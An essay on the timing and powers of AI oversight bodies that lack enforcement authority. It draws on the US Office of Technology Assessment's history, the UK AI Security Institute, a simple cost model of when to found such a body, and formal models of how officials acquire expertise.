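# Should AI oversight agencies be built before there is anything to enforce?

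## What an oversight body without enforcement power is

An oversight body without enforcement power is a public body that can study, test, advise on or publish findings about a technology, but cannot itself issue orders, fines, licenses or bans. Governments tend to create one when a technology is changing quickly and nobody yet knows what the rules for it should be. The US Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 to study new technologies of every kind. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) set up a committee on gene splicing in 1974, and in 2023 Britain and the United States each founded an institute to test advanced artificial intelligence. All four are anticipatory institutions, which study a technology's effects before anyone understands or regulates them well.

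A legislator can vote to found an agency now, with staff and a budget but nothing to enforce, and hope that what it learns will improve later laws. Or she can wait until there are rules and then found an agency to apply them. Britain founded its AI Security Institute early. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee called the institute's work invaluable and pointed out that it "is not a regulator". The committee then listed ten gaps in the country's framework for AI safety, including missing definitions of acceptable risk and weak protection for whistleblowers.

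A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so the label keeps moving to newer systems. Pre-deployment testing is testing by outsiders before a developer releases a model, while the developer can still fix it or hold it back. Kore and Dhawan, in *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes*, describe the usual methods: automated tests of ability, attempts by experts to provoke harmful output, measurements of how much a model helps a person do something dangerous, and trials of systems that act with some autonomy. The British institute does not certify models as safe after testing them.

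### No rules, or someone else's rules

An oversight body may have nothing to enforce because no rules exist yet, or because another agency enforces the many rules in its field. People often confuse these two situations.

Air safety is a familiar example of one agency investigating while another makes and enforces the rules. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes and recommends changes, while the Federal Aviation Administration writes the rules and can ground an aircraft. A good crash report goes to people who can act on it at once. Where no rules exist, investigators first have to persuade somebody to make some. That can take a legislature years, and the finding may be out of date by then. So the record of crash investigators is weak evidence about what an AI institute can do in a country with no AI law. OTA worked both with and without existing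 rules. It wrote about energy, the environment and health care, where federal agencies already enforced many laws, and about technologies that no agency yet regulated.

California passed a frontier AI law, Senate Bill 53, in 2025, and the European Union has its AI Act. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) is about how California is now putting its law into practice. Britain has no such law for frontier models, so in late 2026 a legislator in London faces a different question from one in Sacramento or Brussels.

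By October 2026 the White House and some of the leading AI companies had released a voluntary "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) treats it as a path towards self-regulation. The commitment is a kind of rule, but a company that breaks it breaks no law. In July, *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, suggested that the industry and the administration could soon converge on a firmer arrangement in the form of a regulator modelled on FINRA, the organisation through which American brokerage firms police themselves.

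A government can also deliberately keep its experts out of enforcement. The Tony Blair Institute, in *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*, wants a narrow law on frontier AI but doesn't want the AI Security Institute to enforce it, arguing that acting as a regulator would threaten the institute's standing as a trusted technical body. Ritchie, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, emphasizes the drawback that the institute can advise a developer on reducing a serious risk but cannot compel the developer to act. These positions can be reconciled, because Parliament could create the missing powers and give them to another body. The British government seems to have intended something similar. According to Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, it tabled a clause in October that would let the government inspect AI companies and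 require tests, with politicians applying the sanctions. The European Union instead put its AI safety unit inside the office that implements the AI Act, as Kore and Dhawan note, which ties evaluation directly to enforcement.

Rules can also exist without anyone able to enforce them. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Britain's AI minister, Narayan (2026), recalled that Parliament's early laws to protect children in factories achieved little because the state lacked the capability to enforce them. In 1833 it created an inspectorate, at first with four inspectors for thousands of mills. Narayan concluded that new laws need institutions with deep expertise. That seems right, but the 1833 inspectors could also enter mills and fine the owners. Their example supports staffing enforcement properly, but it doesn't show what experts can do without such powers.

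### Five powers a body may have or lack

To call a body powerless hides a good deal, because a legislature can hand out several powers short of enforcement.

- To demand information. Companies, agencies or laboratories must by law hand over documents, data or models. A body that lacks this power depends on voluntary access, which a company grants by agreement and can withdraw.
- To publish. The body can release its findings, including unwelcome ones, without the permission of the people it studies.
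- To attach conditions to money. Whoever takes the grant must follow the rules that come with it. This works only on people who need the money.
- To require a reply. A minister or a company must answer a recommendation in public, if only to reject it.
- To order or punish. This covers licences, fines, bans and the power to halt a release.

An oversight body has enforcement power only if it can order or punish. The boundary is slightly blurred because a demand for documents is also an order, so it makes sense to draw the line at conduct. A body that can make a company show its model, but cannot make the company change or withhold it, still lacks enforcement power. The powers that the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed as missing fall on both sides of this line. Statutory access to models and mandatory incident reporting would be powers over information, while a power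 to restrict or halt deployment would be enforcement. A research group's proposal, reported in MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group*, would give both kinds of power to one dedicated regulator.

The power to require a reply does not ensure that a government will do what it promises. By convention, British ministers answer the reports of parliamentary committees, and SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* summarises one such answer. The government agreed that AI needed its own legislation and promised to consult on binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models. It also promised to put the AI institute on a statutory footing, meaning that its existence, duties and powers would be set by legislation rather than by a minister. The reply was about as favourable as a committee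 can hope for, but in November 2026 a different committee of MPs reported that the country still had no legislative framework for frontier AI.

The main cases differ most in their power to get information. OTA served the US Congress until 1995, when Congress stopped its funding. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*, federal departments had to give OTA information on request. Its board of twelve legislators, half from each party, could subpoena witnesses and papers by majority vote, so a subpoena needed at least one vote from each party. OTA could publish, but it had no grants to attach conditions to and could not require a reply. By design, it did not recommend specific policies.

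The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC), which advised NIH on gene splicing from 1974 to 2019, could not punish anyone, but it had influence because NIH made its safety guidelines a condition of research funding. A local panel at each institution, the institutional biosafety committee (IBC), reviewed the work.

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, has over a hundred technical experts and publishes research, but no company is legally required to show it a model. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) describes the effect of this in the autumn of 2026, when the White House asked the frontier developers to withhold new models from UK AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. The institute regained access after 17 days. On 12 October the Cabinet Office announced in *Britain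 steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, "following work with leading AI developers and the US Government".

The American counterpart, CAISI, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, became CAISI in June 2025, and was renamed the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* in autumn 2026. It makes voluntary agreements with developers, leads unclassified evaluations of dangerous capabilities and helps write voluntary standards. It also publishes assessments of foreign models such as GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. It did not need anyone's agreement to assess GLM-5.2 because the model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run it.

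### Useful, captured or stalled

Useful knowledge means findings that someone with the power to act used, or that later rules built on. Showing that a finding was useful requires evidence linking it to a decision, such as a bill whose sponsors cite the study or a company's repair of a flaw after testers reported it. OTA produced about 750 assessments, memoranda and other documents, but that number alone doesn't show that anyone read them. The Congressional Research Service credits OTA's assessments with helping to shape laws on national security, energy, the environment and health care. That influence would count as usefulness, though the claim would need to be checked law by law.

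Kore and Dhawan suggest five measures of an institute's success: its effect on policy, on public perception and on industry practice, its contributions to science, and its coordination with other countries. Only the effects on policy and industry practice measure usefulness in the sense meant here. An institute could publish excellent science and hold friendly meetings with ten other institutes without changing anyone's decisions. The test is somewhat unfair, since a committee that drops a bad bill because of a study leaves very little evidence of the study's influence.

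On 29 November 2026 the AI Security Institute (2026) wrote to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham. The Institute warned that AI companies now use AI to build their next models, and that there is evidence of this speeding up development. Burnham read that passage to a committee of MPs the next day, in an exchange that Byrne (2026), the MP who had asked the question, published in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*. Downing Street released the whole letter that afternoon. The finding reached someone able to act on it within a day, which is more than most advisory bodies manage, but it will become useful knowledge only once a decision is based on it.

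The same goes for less prominent work. The AI Security Institute has measured how far open-weight models trail the best closed models in cyber ability, and found that two recent open-weight models match closed models from four to seven months earlier. If a minister used that figure to decide how fast hospitals must patch their systems, the work would qualify.

Capture is a lasting shift in a body's work away from the public interest and towards a particular interest, caused by that interest. Showing capture requires comparing the body's work before and after the shift (which subjects it takes up, which it drops, how it words its conclusions) and finding evidence that the party who gained helped to cause the change. Most accusations offer little evidence of that cause. Kore and Dhawan report that when UK AISI changed its name in 2025, bias and freedom of speech dropped out of its remit, and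 "societal impacts" became "societal resilience" in its public materials. Critics objected that this left a whole range of harms unaddressed. But a minister announced the change openly, and a government may set new priorities for its own institute. The change would be capture only if a particular interest had been behind it, and it is hard to say how much proof that charge needs.

A body stalls when it continues to exist but loses the staff, access, leadership or audience it needs to do its job. An outsider can detect much of this by counting: technical staff who leave without a successor, months with no director, the share of new frontier models that testers saw before release, and the number of studies that legislators ask for. These signs have to persist, so the seventeen days UK AISI went without new models were an interruption, though seventeen months would be a stall. OTA is an extreme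 case, better described as closed. Congress cut off its funding but never repealed its statute, so the office still exists in law but has no staff, budget or board.

A single body can meet more than one of these descriptions, and its closure does not show whether it was useful. OTA may have informed good laws for two decades before Congress shut it. A captured body can do honest work on subjects its patron does not care about, and its funding may be secure because the patron has every reason to maintain it. A body can also publish a report every year for decades without anyone acting on it. Ranking these bodies by lifespan would put the RAC, at 45 years, well ahead of OTA, at 23, without considering the findings of either.

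## The argument for building early and the argument for waiting

A legislator choosing between founding an agency now and waiting for rules faces a problem that David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, a government could easily change its course, but nobody knows enough about its harmful effects to justify interfering. By the time the effects are plain, the technology is hard to change, and control has, in Collingridge's words, "become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

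The effects of a technology depend on what people build with it and how others adapt, so many of them don't exist until it has spread. As it spreads, the people who make, sell and rely on it gain reasons to defend it. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, reviews several decades of regulation and finds that this dilemma is real but has seldom prevented effective regulation. Regulators did well when a new technology caused familiar kinds of harm, such as a new engine emitting known pollutants. They also kept airliners and most nuclear plants safe without fully understanding how such systems fail, by requiring several layers of protection. They had more trouble with technologies that lack clear boundaries, and the article counts artificial intelligence among these. The term covers many different capabilities, so a law that regulates "artificial intelligence" as a single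 category can restrict harmless uses and miss dangerous ones.

An expert body could help here by breaking "AI" down into particular risks. But according to the article, this kind of work has a poor record too. Formal technology assessment has rarely guided decisions in advance, and has tended to drift towards easier questions or turn into procedure.

Collingridge's remedies for his dilemma were mostly ways to limit the damage from mistakes, and he did not expect better forecasts to solve the problem. According to Genus and Stirling, many people who cite the dilemma overlook these remedies. He wanted governments to keep several options open, prefer choices with low fixed costs, and find and correct errors faster. A small advisory body fits this approach well. It forbids nothing, a government can close it, and it may notice an error sooner than anyone else.

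### Three premises, and who disputes them

The argument for founding an AI oversight agency early has three premises: expertise takes years to build, the need for it may come with less warning than that, and laws written without it are worse. If all three hold, a government that waits until the need is obvious will have to choose between a bad law and a long delay.

The fullest current argument for building AI oversight early comes from the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), a research organisation. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) argue that governments should hold back from heavy regulation for now while building the ability to regulate well later. They assume that AI as consequential as the industrial revolution may arrive within ten years, that nobody knows what it will be able to do, and that a technology with such military importance will come under some government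 oversight anyway. Germany took a step in this direction on 8 June 2026, when its National Security Council decided to found an AI Security Institute, which LawAI describes as part of a shift towards strengthening the government's own understanding of frontier models.

The evidence for the three premises is uneven. On the first, Winter and Bullock say that recruiting scarce experts, setting up secure testing and designing legal powers "takes years", but they don't say how many. The time probably depends on money. Britain gives its institute roughly ten times the funding of the American one, by their account, and had recruited more than 100 technical experts within three years of founding it.

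The second premise has better support. Winter and Bullock point to Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic that found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, many of them critical. They note that releasing a model like that to the public without warning would probably have broken no law but could have done serious harm. A government with no one able to assess it would have had little time to find someone.

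Their examples of bad law are less convincing. California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model on a base whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. But Winter and Bullock also report that earlier drafts of the bill had a more flexible definition, and that legislators probably added the cost threshold to reassure start-ups. If so, the flaw came from bargaining, and better experts might not have prevented it. Congress still had the Office of Technology Assessment to advise it when it passed another of their examples, a 1992 law on home taping that personal computers soon made obsolete.

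Opponents of building early mostly want to wait for evidence. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) collects several of their statements. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, would keep existing rules until researchers understand AI's marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds to that of other computer systems. Bommasani and sixteen co-authors ask for a high standard of evidence before any "highly committal policy". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, would let experimentation go ahead unless a technology poses a concrete, near-term threat, and would use targeted laws to deal with specific abuses (R Street Institute, *The high price of regulating AI*).

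Few of these arguments against rules apply to a body that only studies and tests. Somebody has to measure the marginal risk that Casado wants to understand. Casper and colleagues argue that a demand for evidence should lead first to policies that produce it. They warn that postponing transparency rules for lack of evidence makes the evidence harder to get.

Other critics would skip the advisory stage and license or prohibit advanced systems now. Winter and Bullock reply partly that sweeping restrictions have little chance of passing soon, and that capacity would be useful in the meantime. But their own programme includes some legal duties, since they want companies to be required to report to government. They estimate that an abandoned American reporting rule would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. Their case is therefore stronger for a body that can demand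 information than for one that depends on voluntary access.

### A model of when to start

A small calculation shows what the choice of timing depends on. All the numbers in it are illustrative.

Suppose a body takes L years to become competent and costs c a year to run. The need for it arises T years from now, and each year of need without a competent body costs the country d. A government that founds the body only when the need arises will go through L unprepared years. A government that starts now has a head start of T years. It avoids all L unprepared years if T is at least as long as L, and otherwise it avoids T of them. The saving is the smaller of the two numbers, min(L, T), and the price is T extra years of running costs. Nobody knows T in advance, so the comparison uses averages over the possible dates, written E[ ]. Starting now pays if

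d × E[min(L, T)] > c × E[T]

Suppose an oversight agency takes three years to become competent and costs $60 million a year, and the need for it is equally likely to arise after one, three or eight years.

| Need arises after | Unprepared years avoided | Extra running cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1 | $60 million |
| 3 years | 3 | $180 million |
| 8 years | 3 | $480 million |
| Average | 2⅓ | $240 million |

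Dividing $240 million by 2⅓ gives about $103 million. If a year of unpreparedness costs more than that, the government should start now.

Most of the expense comes from the distant date. If the need were certain to arise within three years, starting now would be worthwhile if d exceeded $60 million, the body's own annual cost. If it were certain to arise after eight, d would have to exceed $160 million, and the government would do better to wait five years and then begin. The case for waiting therefore depends heavily on how early warning signs appear. If they reliably appeared three years ahead, a government would lose nothing by waiting for them. If they appeared only one year ahead, starting now would be better than waiting for them if d exceeded $135 million.

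The value of early expertise also depends on how quickly it goes out of date. If only half of what the staff learned is still useful when the need arises, the threshold doubles to about $206 million. This could easily happen in AI, where a test designed for one generation of models may be of little use for the next.

Other assumptions push the threshold down. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) argues that when a risk spreads quickly through a connected system, the costs of delay tend to multiply while those of early action only add up. Suppose the damage doubles with each unprepared year, so that three such years cost d, 2d and 4d. The head start then saves 6d on average, and starting now pays if the first year's damage exceeds just $40 million. (The paper uses the argument to support early intervention generally, including extra safeguards after interim tests, which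 presupposes that somebody is running the tests.)

Winter and Bullock go much further and would have governments spend almost without limit, even with a 95% chance of wasting the money. In the model, a body with only a 5% chance of being useful needs a d of about $2.1 billion a year, which is small compared with a second industrial revolution. Anyone who accepts their first assumption should therefore not worry much about the budget. Anyone who rejects it will object to the probabilities. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton researchers whom Casper and colleagues also quote, say there are no past data to calibrate such predictions.

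So far the body has cost only money. Suppose it also does harm worth h in each year before the need arises, by reassuring people falsely or by giving politicians a reason to put off a useful law. The condition becomes

d × E[min(L, T)] > (c + h) × E[T]

Raising h to $60 million also doubles the threshold to about $206 million. If d is $150 million, starting early is worthwhile only if h is below about $28 million.

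Delaying a law can do more damage if the delay continues after the law is needed. Suppose the body's existence delays a necessary law by k years, each as costly as a year of unpreparedness. The saving then falls to E[min(L, T)] − k. A one-year delay raises the threshold to $180 million, and a two-year delay raises it to $720 million. If the delay is two and a third years or longer, starting early is never worthwhile, however large d is, because the harm from the delay grows along with the stakes. For anyone who believes the stakes are enormous, the running costs are negligible, but the risk that the body will delay a law is a serious concern.

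The model also assumes that the body's competence is useful. If no minister, regulator or company acts on what the body knows, its absence does no harm, so d is zero and no starting date is justified.

### Lock-in, excuses and false reassurance

People who set up an oversight agency early must choose what it studies when they know least, and those choices tend to last. They hire specialists in current risks, who build tests for those risks and train successors. Collingridge worried about experts for this reason. Genus and Stirling describe what he called the "Kehoe" problem, after the leading authority on environmental lead in the 1930s, whose findings determined a mistaken limit for safe exposure. When one expert dominates a field, nobody is there to correct him, and the same could happen with a government's only technical institute.

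Testing bodies are also likely to favour what is easy to measure. For example, Casper and colleagues note that developers can readily train a language model to avoid openly hostile statements about a social group, but subtler bias in its associations persists and is harder to detect. They also cite a review that found many tests meant to measure harmlessness mostly tracked a model's general ability.

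Waiting does not prevent lock-in, because an agency founded during a crisis will take its questions from that crisis. It is better to plan for revision. Katzman, Dillahunt and Green (2025) write about software developers in *Anticipation Is More Than Prediction*, but their advice also applies to oversight agencies. They treat anticipation as building the capacity to respond to harms, and would not judge it by the accuracy of forecasts, since preventing a foreseen harm makes the forecast wrong. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) similarly recommends evaluation methods flexible enough for different kinds of progress. Lock-in is therefore more a reason to design the agency carefully, and to expect some of its early work to be wasted, than a reason to delay founding it.

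The worry that an early institute could become an excuse for delay is harder to answer. Casper and colleagues describe how the tobacco and fossil fuel industries held off regulation for years by insisting that the science was unsettled. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress to take no action on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence". People who want to delay AI regulation could point to an official institute that is always studying the question, even if its staff would hate being used this way. Liu (2026), in *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers*, similarly fears that the voluntary system for reviewing frontier models that the White House set up in June 2026 could stand in for a law indefinitely.

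Liu compares two earlier voluntary schemes. NIST published a cybersecurity framework in 2014. By 2017 the White House had made federal agencies adopt it, with their computing budgets at risk if they did badly, and several states later gave companies that followed such standards a defence against lawsuits over data breaches. The Obama administration introduced its Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights in 2012 and promised to turn it into law. A draft bill appeared in 2015, but industry and consumer groups both attacked it and nobody in Congress sponsored it. Liu argues that the outcomes differed because the executive branch could impose the first scheme on its own agencies and contractors, whereas the second needed a statute to reach private companies. A law on frontier AI developers would be more like the second case, although the government can put pressure on developers that want its contracts.

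Neither case shows that a voluntary scheme prevented a law. The privacy bill might have failed anyway, and Britain might still lack its promised AI law if it had never founded an institute. Evidence that a body had served as an excuse would be legislators or ministers citing its work as a reason to delay a bill that otherwise had the votes. The objection is also in tension with the opposite worry, discussed by Winter and Bullock, that officials with new capacity will look for reasons to use it and regulate hastily. A body could have either effect, but hardly both on the same bill. As a precaution, a legislature could set the consequences when it founds the body, through what Winter and Bullock call if-then commitments, which are rules that take effect when a specified event occurs. It would then have less room to postpone a decision later.

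A safety institute can give false reassurance even when everyone acts in good faith. Voters and ministers hear that it has tested a model and assume that somebody would have stopped the model if it were dangerous. A run of uneventful tests strengthens that assumption. Casper and colleagues recall that nine successful launches before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 helped lead engineers to neglect safety warnings. The harm depends on whether people drop other precautions because the institute exists. A hospital might, for instance, skip its own checks on a model that a government has already examined. The institute can reduce this risk by saying plainly what it did not test and by refusing to certify anything, as the British institute does. That probably works better on hospital engineers than on voters, who are less likely to read the caveats.

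### Why staff would learn what they cannot act on

The last objection is that people have less reason to do the hard work of learning a field if they aren't allowed to act on what they learn. Political scientists have studied this problem with formal models, two of which fit the case fairly well.

*Collective Decision-Making and Standing Committees* (Gilligan and Krehbiel, 1987) models a legislature and one of its committees. At first neither knows exactly what a policy will lead to. The committee can do the work to find out, and then it proposes a bill. The legislature can see whether the committee did the work, but not what it learned. Under an open rule, the legislature may amend the bill. If the two want different things, the committee writes its bill to reveal only part of what it knows, and the legislature, aware of this, makes its own choice while much is still uncertain. The committee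 therefore gains little from learning more, and often doesn't do the work even when the legislature would have benefited from the knowledge.

Under a closed rule, the legislature must accept the committee's bill unchanged or keep the existing policy, which gives the committee more influence and more reason to study the issue. Gilligan and Krehbiel find that a legislature often benefits from restricting itself this way, as long as the committee's aims aren't extremely different from its own and expertise isn't too hard to acquire. An advisory body is worse off than a committee under the open rule, because it cannot put a bill to a vote.

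Gailmard and Patty (2007), in *Slackers and Zealots*, model the careers of officials over two periods. In each period, the legislature decides how much discretion an official has, meaning how far the official may move policy from a default. Some officials are zealots, who care about policy, and others are slackers, who care only about pay. The legislature cannot tell them apart. In the first period, an official can invest in becoming an expert by learning how circumstances will affect the result of a policy. Jobs outside government pay better.

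Slackers never become experts in this model, because they gain nothing from expertise. Zealots become experts only if they expect to keep their jobs and to have enough discretion to use what they learn. The legislature gives no discretion to officials it expects to learn nothing. This leaves two stable results, one in which nobody learns anything and officials carry out the default policy, and one in which the zealots become experts and stay. Neutral experts, who would serve any master equally well, never appear, so Gailmard and Patty conclude that a legislature can have either "politicized competence" or no competence.

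Gailmard and Patty restrict this argument to expertise that loses some of its value when an official leaves. If it applied to all expertise, the staff of a body without enforcement power would not learn, because they have no discretion over policy. The body would never become competent, and the head start in the timing model would be worth nothing. But people acquire general skills anyway, because other employers value them. Someone who learns to test an AI model for dangerous abilities can take that skill to a company or a university. An advisory body should therefore find it easier to build technical skill than knowledge of how to draft and apply rules, which hardly anyone outside government will pay for. However, other employers can also easily poach its technical staff, because their skills are useful elsewhere.

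Staff may also have other kinds of discretion. Choosing which risks to study and publishing the results without permission gives them some influence over issues they care about, and that may be enough to motivate a zealot. The hope of future powers could also motivate zealots, since they study in the first period largely because they expect discretion in the second. A British official who joined in 2023 expecting an AI law to follow had more reason to learn how to regulate than one who has since seen the promised law fail to arrive.

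A legislature can strengthen these motives by giving up some of its freedom in how it responds to the body's advice. Stephenson (2011), in *Information Acquisition and Institutional Design*, describes a trade-off between making the best use of information once officials have it and encouraging them to gather it. Once a report is written, ministers do best to take what they like from it and ignore the rest, but staff who expect this will put less work into the report. The legislature would get better advice if it promised to vote on the body's main recommendations without amending them, or at least made ministers answer each one in public.

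## How the Office of Technology Assessment turned questions into reports

No congressional committee had to vote on an OTA report, answer it or even read it. The staff's only assurance was that someone powerful had asked for the work, and OTA designed much of its method to keep such people satisfied.

Congress created the office because it distrusted the information it got from the executive branch. In the 1972 House debate, Charles Mosher, a Republican, complained that members were "constantly outmanned and outgunned" by the agencies' experts. The office's task under the law was to give early warning of the good and bad effects of technology, but the law never defined "technology assessment", as Keiper points out in *Science and Congress* (2005). Academics couldn't agree on a definition, and in practice the term came to mean whatever OTA was doing at the time.

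OTA's budget grew from $2 million for 1974 to $21.3 million for 1995, according to the Congressional Research Service, though in inflation-adjusted terms it peaked in 1992. Congress capped the permanent staff at 130 in 1978 and at 143 from 1985, and OTA also relied heavily on contractors. Its roughly 750 publications include background papers and workshop proceedings. According to Keiper, the mature OTA published twenty to thirty reports a year, and each project cost about half a million dollars.

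### From a letter to a printed report

In 1983 the Reagan administration set out to test many more federal employees with the polygraph, or lie detector, which records bodily responses while an examiner asks questions. People with access to highly classified material could lose that access if they refused a test. On 3 February the House Committee on Government Operations wrote to the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) to ask whether the tests worked. OTA answered nine months later with *Scientific Validity of Polygraph Testing* (1983), a technical memorandum that was narrower and quicker than a full assessment but produced in much the same way.

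The committee's Democratic chairman, Jack Brooks, and its senior Republican, Frank Horton, made the request. By law a chairman could ask alone, but Keiper reports that OTA also insisted on the senior minority member's consent, to keep requests from becoming too partisan. The drawback was that OTA worked for a small number of senior legislators. An ordinary member could not commission a study and had little reason to care whether OTA did good work.

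A request then went to OTA's board of legislators, the Technology Assessment Board. Before the Board made the final decision, staff checked whether they had the resources and whether interest in the subject was "broad and bipartisan", according to OTA's *The Assessment Process*. The two parties had equal votes on the Board, so neither could approve a study alone.

These equal votes did not protect OTA at first, because Board members could place their own aides on its staff. Balanced voting can control which questions an office takes up, but whoever picks the staff still has a good deal of influence over the answers. In May 1977, when Senator Edward Kennedy was chairman, OTA's first director, Emilio Daddario, abruptly resigned. Newspapers reported that Kennedy had forced him out to make room for a longtime aide. A Republican left the Board a week later, complaining of a "one-man operation",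 and a prominent Democrat on the Board also accused Kennedy of using OTA for his own political ends. Kennedy denied trying to monopolize the office, and Daddario denied that anyone had pushed him out. But the episode damaged OTA's reputation, and the next director, Russell Peterson, took hiring away from the Board. When a senator threatened to halve the budget over this, Peterson replied that he would rather have half the budget and a credible organization.

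OTA's research teams usually had two to six people, often a mix of natural and social scientists. For the polygraph study, OTA supplied the project director, Fred Wood, and brought in Leonard Saxe, a psychologist at Boston University, as principal investigator. The team reviewed the published research and surveyed federal agencies about their use of the polygraph. It ran no experiments because the statute forbade OTA to operate laboratories or test facilities.

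One weakness of this arrangement was that teams learned little from each other. In 1992 OTA's director asked five staff members to examine eighteen of its full reports and collect the opinions of congressional staff and outside experts. The resulting report, *Policy Analysis at OTA* (1993), describes nine research programmes with different habits and new project directors who felt "somewhat adrift". Programme managers had picked the eighteen reports as examples of good work, so the faults the reviewers found were probably more common in OTA's output as a whole.

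Each major study also had an advisory panel, which met two or three times to suggest approaches and criticize drafts. The polygraph panel had twelve members, including the president of a polygraph firm, a trade union official and two psychologists, David Lykken and David Raskin, whose experiments the study had to evaluate. OTA wanted panel members to disagree while the draft could still change. It did not ask them to agree, and it kept responsibility for the conclusions. This worked less well for people whom no organization represented. Wood later wrote that the process was time-consuming and could still fall short of full balance. In six of the eighteen reports, the 1993 reviewers rated the analysis of different groups' positions poor or fair.

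OTA then sent drafts to outside reviewers. For the polygraph study, it got information or comments from the FBI, the CIA, the National Security Agency, working polygraph examiners and a civil liberties group. The two intelligence agencies believed the polygraph was useful for screening employees. OTA recorded their opinion but rejected it as evidence of validity, so in this case at least, the agencies under study had no veto. Finally, the Board authorized the report's release. The requesting committee received it first, every member of Congress got a summary, and then OTA published it.

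The memorandum gave no overall figure for the polygraph's accuracy, because accuracy depends on the examiner, the type of questions and the purpose of the test. OTA found some evidence that the polygraph detected deception better than chance in investigations of specific crimes, though with considerable error rates. The administration wanted to expand employee screening, but OTA found only four studies relevant to it. All four had serious flaws, and none had tested the uses that the administration proposed. OTA concluded that the research did not establish that screening was valid, and warned that innocent people might fail.

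A full assessment normally set out options for Congress, but the polygraph memorandum did not, because the committee had asked only about validity. Options were the weakest part of many OTA reports. About eight of the eighteen reports in the 1993 sample hardly analysed their options, so a reader could not learn what an option would cost or whether it would work. When the reviewers asked project directors how they had developed options, the most common answers were brainstorming by the staff and the "project director sitting and thinking".

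OTA was also less strict about avoiding recommendations than its reputation suggests. Seven of the eighteen reports contained explicit or implicit ones. The Technology Assessment Act does not prohibit recommendations, though many staff members believed it did, and the reviewers could find no written rule against them from the Board or a director. Most of the congressional staff they interviewed thought recommendations were risky, but many of the same people said OTA might be obliged to make one when the evidence was overwhelming.

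### What happened to the polygraph study

In 1988 Congress passed the Employee Polygraph Protection Act, which strictly limited employers' use of lie detectors. Keiper writes that Congress did so "based in no small part" on OTA's findings, and the act is a standard example of OTA's influence.

The connection is plausible. The study came first, it covered the right subject, and the doubts it raised about screening applied to private companies at least as much as to spy agencies. People on the other side of the argument also knew about it. The American Polygraph Association (1983) printed a piece by OTA's director and an OTA report in its journal, alongside Justice Department testimony on the administration's plans.

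But the committee had asked about the federal government, and the Act restricted private employers while leaving the government's own testing alone. The same House committee had also concluded in 1965 and 1976, before OTA's study, that there was not enough evidence for the polygraph's validity. Validity was only part of the dispute. A Congressional Research Service paper (1985) on employers' use of the polygraph also discusses the invasion of privacy, which OTA had deliberately left out. Drug wholesalers, jewellers and a motel chain all testified at House hearings on an earlier bill, according to the contents of a journal issue from the American Polygraph Association (1985). Legislators who voted for the 1988 Act therefore had several possible reasons, and we can't tell from the sequence of events how many would have voted differently without OTA.

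The finding had less visible effect on the question the committee had asked. More than twenty years later, the Department of Energy was still using polygraphs for general screening. It had once expected the programme to cover over 20,000 employees, but later cut this to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*. In October 2006 the department stopped giving tests without a specific cause, and it described its new rules as closer to the advice of the National Academy of Sciences (Congressional Research Service, 2007). The Academy had questioned the validity of screening in 2002, nineteen years after OTA did.

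So the polygraph study probably counts as useful knowledge but deserves less credit than it usually gets. It gave people who were already trying to restrict the tests a respectable scientific argument.

### What happened to the missile defence studies

In March 1983, President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan for a shield against ballistic missiles. OTA first published on it in April 1984, in a background paper by Ashton Carter, a physicist working under contract. Carter wrote the paper without the usual advisory panel and concluded that the chance of a shield working as advertised was too remote to base national policy on.

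The White House and the Pentagon objected strongly to the paper. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accused OTA of political bias and of disclosing sensitive information. Experts from the missile defence programme and from Los Alamos, a nuclear weapons laboratory, disputed Carter's technical claims. OTA's director, John Gibbons, asked three analysts to review the paper, and they advised him not to withdraw it. Heritage complained that all three were unsympathetic to missile defence. Gibbons would have been in a stronger position if supporters of the programme had criticized the paper before he published it. Even Heritage praised OTA's quality controls in general, and its main concern was work that the Board had neither requested nor reviewed.

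OTA's next report on the subject, in 1985, was more thorough and more cautious, but still gave supporters of the shield little hope. A much longer study in 1988, about 900 pages in its classified version, concluded that defences could destroy at best a "modest fraction" of incoming Soviet missiles. This caused another uproar, and Senator Jesse Helms called OTA's work on the subject "pernicious and distorted". Rush Holt, a physicist and former congressman, later defended the work, saying OTA had seen that the technology wouldn't work as claimed and had said so. The more careful process improved the reports but didn't win over the programme's supporters, who disliked the conclusions.

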